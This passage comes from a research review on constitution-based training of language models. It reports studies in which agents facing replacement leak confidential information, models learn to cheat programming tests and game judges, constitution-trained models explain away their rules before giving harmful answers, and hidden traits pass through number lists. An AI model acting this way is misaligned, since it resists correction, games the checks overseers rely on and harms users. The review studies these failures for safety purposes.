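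| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Average win rate across the 58 principles | | 0.455 | 0.459 |

Fifteen principles were enough, according to the safety benchmarks. But the last row shows that both trained models followed the principles slightly worse, on average, than the original model. For each principle, a judge compared each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the original model's, so a win rate of 0.5 would mean no difference.

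Win rates varied widely by principle. The model trained on all 58 principles won 62.7% of comparisons under a principle against aggression and 62.0% under one urging caution about medical advice, but only 25.7% under one about friendliness and 24.7% under one about putting humanity first. This mostly fits *C3AI*'s suggestion that prohibitions are easier to follow than abstract aims, but the principle with the lowest win rate, on ethical sensitivity, is also worded negatively.

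Another possibility is that the model learned only to be cautious in general, whichever principle had produced the label. Cautious answers would win under principles about aggression or medical advice and lose under one about friendliness. This would also explain why 15 principles worked as well as 58. But the judge was a small model, Llama-3-8B, whose choices under a wider set of 185 principles matched people's only 57.8% of the time, so mistakes by the judge may explain some of the low win rates.

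Recent commercial models do much better on tests of this kind. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then has an automated auditor try to provoke violations over several turns of conversation. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in much more than their constitution training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the labels.

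### Identical examples, different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the fine-tuning examples the same and changed what the model read beforehand. The examples were chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. A model could infer from them that it should favour affordable things or American things, or it could learn only the cheese preferences.

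The researchers wrote two constitutions, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They generated documents discussing each constitution and trained a separate copy of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples. The first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less strongly.

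A model learns from labels what to do in the sampled cases, but it has to learn what those cases have in common from something else. Two developers could therefore train on the same correct labels and get models with different values.

Li and colleagues also tried this on a more serious problem, using a test that resembles Anthropic's blackmail dilemma. An email agent is about to be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information. The fine-tuning data contained only ordinary conversations.

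| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the constitution, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The researchers wrote this constitution specifically to address self-preservation, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so the documents covered the subject of the test. A general constitution might help less. The documents also helped most when examples were scarce. With up to 80,000 conversations, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on written reasoning alone also brought its rate close to zero, though by then the test was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

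How early the model is trained on such material may matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections based on a constitution to about 10% of the documents used to pretrain models with three billion parameters. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same ones only at the end. The first model followed the constitution more closely and did 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice in moral dilemmas it had not been trained on. With smaller models and less data, that gap was only about 4 points.

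Late reflections were at least as good as early ones at making a model resist jailbreaks, and the benefits of either schedule shrank when the later fine-tuning conversations didn't match the character in the reflections. The result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' success with late documents, but those documents discussed the constitution at length, whereas the reflections averaged 53 tokens. The models trained on reflections were also about a tenth the size of those in Li and colleagues' main test.

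### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Developers usually train a model further after training it on a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether the constitution's effects survive later training that rewards the opposite behaviour. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and wrote constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two are useful because the original model has neither preference, so if either appears, it must come from the training.

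The model learned the constitution in three stages. It trained on about 25 million tokens of documents describing the rules, then on its own answers to relevant questions, after judges had filtered them for consistency with the constitution. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a Claude model as the judge. By the end, the model nearly always picked the listed cheeses and the American companies, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model.

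The researchers then rewarded harmful answers, but only when the request was disguised in a particular way. Sixty steps of this training raised the original model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 8% to 82%. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% at that point, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model given the same training.

It helped somewhat to have the judge keep scoring some of the other prompts by the constitution, and the rate after 120 steps was then 65%. But a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned the bad behaviour about as slowly as the others, so the delay doesn't seem to come from the rule. Perhaps any long course of extra training makes a model slower to change in a new direction.

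The second opposing reward came from programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Training on these tasks raised the original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions scored by the constitution judge, which made up about a quarter of each training step, made no difference. Some of those questions were about not gaming a metric, but they were single-turn conversations, and the lesson did not carry over to programming.

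The constitution kept some influence over behaviour that the new rewards didn't cover. After learning to cheat at programming, the constitution-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original on short writing tasks. The cheese preference also mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even under unrelated further training.

After training on disguised requests, the constitution-trained models usually reconciled the reward with their rules by writing that the rules did not apply. They wrote this in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers. For example, one wrote that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model wrote that its rules did not apply before only 34% of its harmful answers, and it often gave no justification.

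Under each constitution, a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it, so the text did not cause the harmful answers. A more likely cause is that the filtered examples had taught the models to refer to their rules before answering. The later reward depended on the answer, so the models could keep citing the rules while reaching different conclusions. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

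Khursheed and colleagues call their harmful-answer reward very contrived. No sensible developer would reward harmful answers on purpose, but a developer could much more easily make the mistake of rewarding programs that pass a faulty test. Half of the samples in each batch also had the disguise. The researchers studied one fairly small model, trained it once on each constitution, and adjusted only small add-on matrices instead of all its parameters.

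### Whether it helps to explain the rules

Both of these projects compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and they reached different conclusions.

Li and colleagues started with five bare rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other added more detailed subrules. Both made the models behave better in the email agent test. The explanations were especially good at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

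Khursheed and colleagues compared models trained on bare rules, on rules that apply because the constitution assigns them, and on rules derived from loyalty to America. After the opposing training, all three were about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often.

| | Li and colleagues | Khursheed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons offered | Why each rule makes sense | American interests, or the constitution's authority |
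| Version without reasons | Short rules | Rules with detailed clarifications |
| Later training against the rules | None | Direct rewards for breaking them |
| Training runs per constitution | Four | One |

The opposing rewards are the most obvious difference. A reason helps a model decide cases that its training leaves open, and rewarding the wrong answer leaves far fewer of those cases. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between their constitutions even before the opposing training.

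The content of the reasons probably matters too. One constitution forbids harm mainly because harmful answers would damage the world's trust in American AI. A model could accept that reason and still excuse harm that nobody is likely to trace back to it. The bare rules also included clarifications much like the subrules that had already removed part of the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, so adding reasons had less room to help.

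The results are therefore compatible. Good explanations seem to help a model apply its rules to unfamiliar situations, but there's no evidence yet that they keep the model following those rules when training rewards breaking them. Repeating the opposing training on models that had learned Li and colleagues' rules with explanations would test this directly.

### Training against a judge's mistakes

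A reward can work against the constitution without anyone intending it, because the judge makes mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in the labels average out over many samples, but consistent bias doesn't. If the judge tends to overrate long or confident answers, the model can raise its score by writing longer or more confident ones. This is over-optimisation, and the stock reassurances that the 2022 model added to its replies were an early example. Even a mostly accurate judge can cause this problem, because training makes whatever the judge accepts more common, including answers it accepts by mistake. A mostly accurate judge can fill a Rainbow Teaming archive with false alarms in the same way.

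Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 steps of training:

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
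| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong solutions that judges accepted were often fluent. In one, from a slightly larger model, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end, but even the best didn't make the model more accurate. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't produce a detectable gain for the smallest model either, so the judge doesn't explain the lack of improvement in the last row. A larger model gained about five percentage points from that reward. All the models were small, and the test covered only mathematics.

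Similar problems occur when a judge applies written criteria, which is closer to labelling with a constitution. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three frontier models later checked its verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

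With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, and the most common was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion. A principle with several requirements may therefore be easier to exploit than several short principles.

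A strong judge can't make up for gaps in the text it follows. Judges given the criteria preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included and rarely penalised these faults.

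Stopping training early helps if the developer can tell when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's performance on an independent medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. Its score on the measure it was exploiting kept rising to 72%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have kept training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. They put the criteria in the model's prompt, let it answer, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria:

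Δ = average of (log-probability without the criteria − log-probability with them)

As the model learns to act on the criteria unprompted, Δ rises toward zero. With the weak judge, Δ stopped rising at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked. Δ comes close to measuring the fourth premise, since it compares the model's behaviour with and without the text. But it has been checked on only four main training runs, and it can't detect gaps in the criteria.

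### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also pass on traits that neither the constitution nor the samples mention. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number in the right format. A student model fine-tuned on the lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

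The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, but a person reading the data would find nothing to remove. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, training it to imitate those numbers can also move it toward the teacher's other preferences.

In constitution-based training, a model that rewrites samples acts as the teacher. A judge that only chooses between samples can pass on much less information, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that it can still transmit a trait. Their neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge, a second copy of the same model, calculated how much more likely it was to produce each list when instructed to love a certain animal. The student then trained to prefer the list with the largest increase over the one with the smallest.

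The student rated lions higher than a control model did on 96% of the test questions, but on only 4% when the researchers reversed the labels. The figures for cats were 80% and 2%, and the method mostly failed for pandas.

These labels were unusual, however, because the judge never answered a question about quality. When the researchers asked it to pick one of two lists, as an ordinary judge would, the effect was much weaker and often in the wrong direction. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but it's weak evidence that ordinary constitution-based labels do.

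Researchers disagree about the exact conditions for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this isn't necessary. They trained many pairs of small models on number lists and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every comparable control.

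| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though having one makes it far stronger and more reliable.

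Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when they trained medium-sized add-on matrices and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on context. A student trained under one system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of training add-on matrices. That's probably too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the parameters of a small model.

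Ordinary text may carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that only selects existing preference data that agrees with a biased teacher. Tang and colleagues cite it as one of the few cases in which a preference passed between different model families. A judge that filters data with a constitution also selects existing samples.

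The risk is therefore probably greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write or rewrite training data for the next, as Anthropic does with Claude. A judge from another model family should weaken the effect, though it may interpret the constitution differently. Checking the samples against the constitution won't catch a trait that isn't visible in them, so the developer also has to test the trained model for traits the constitution doesn't mention.
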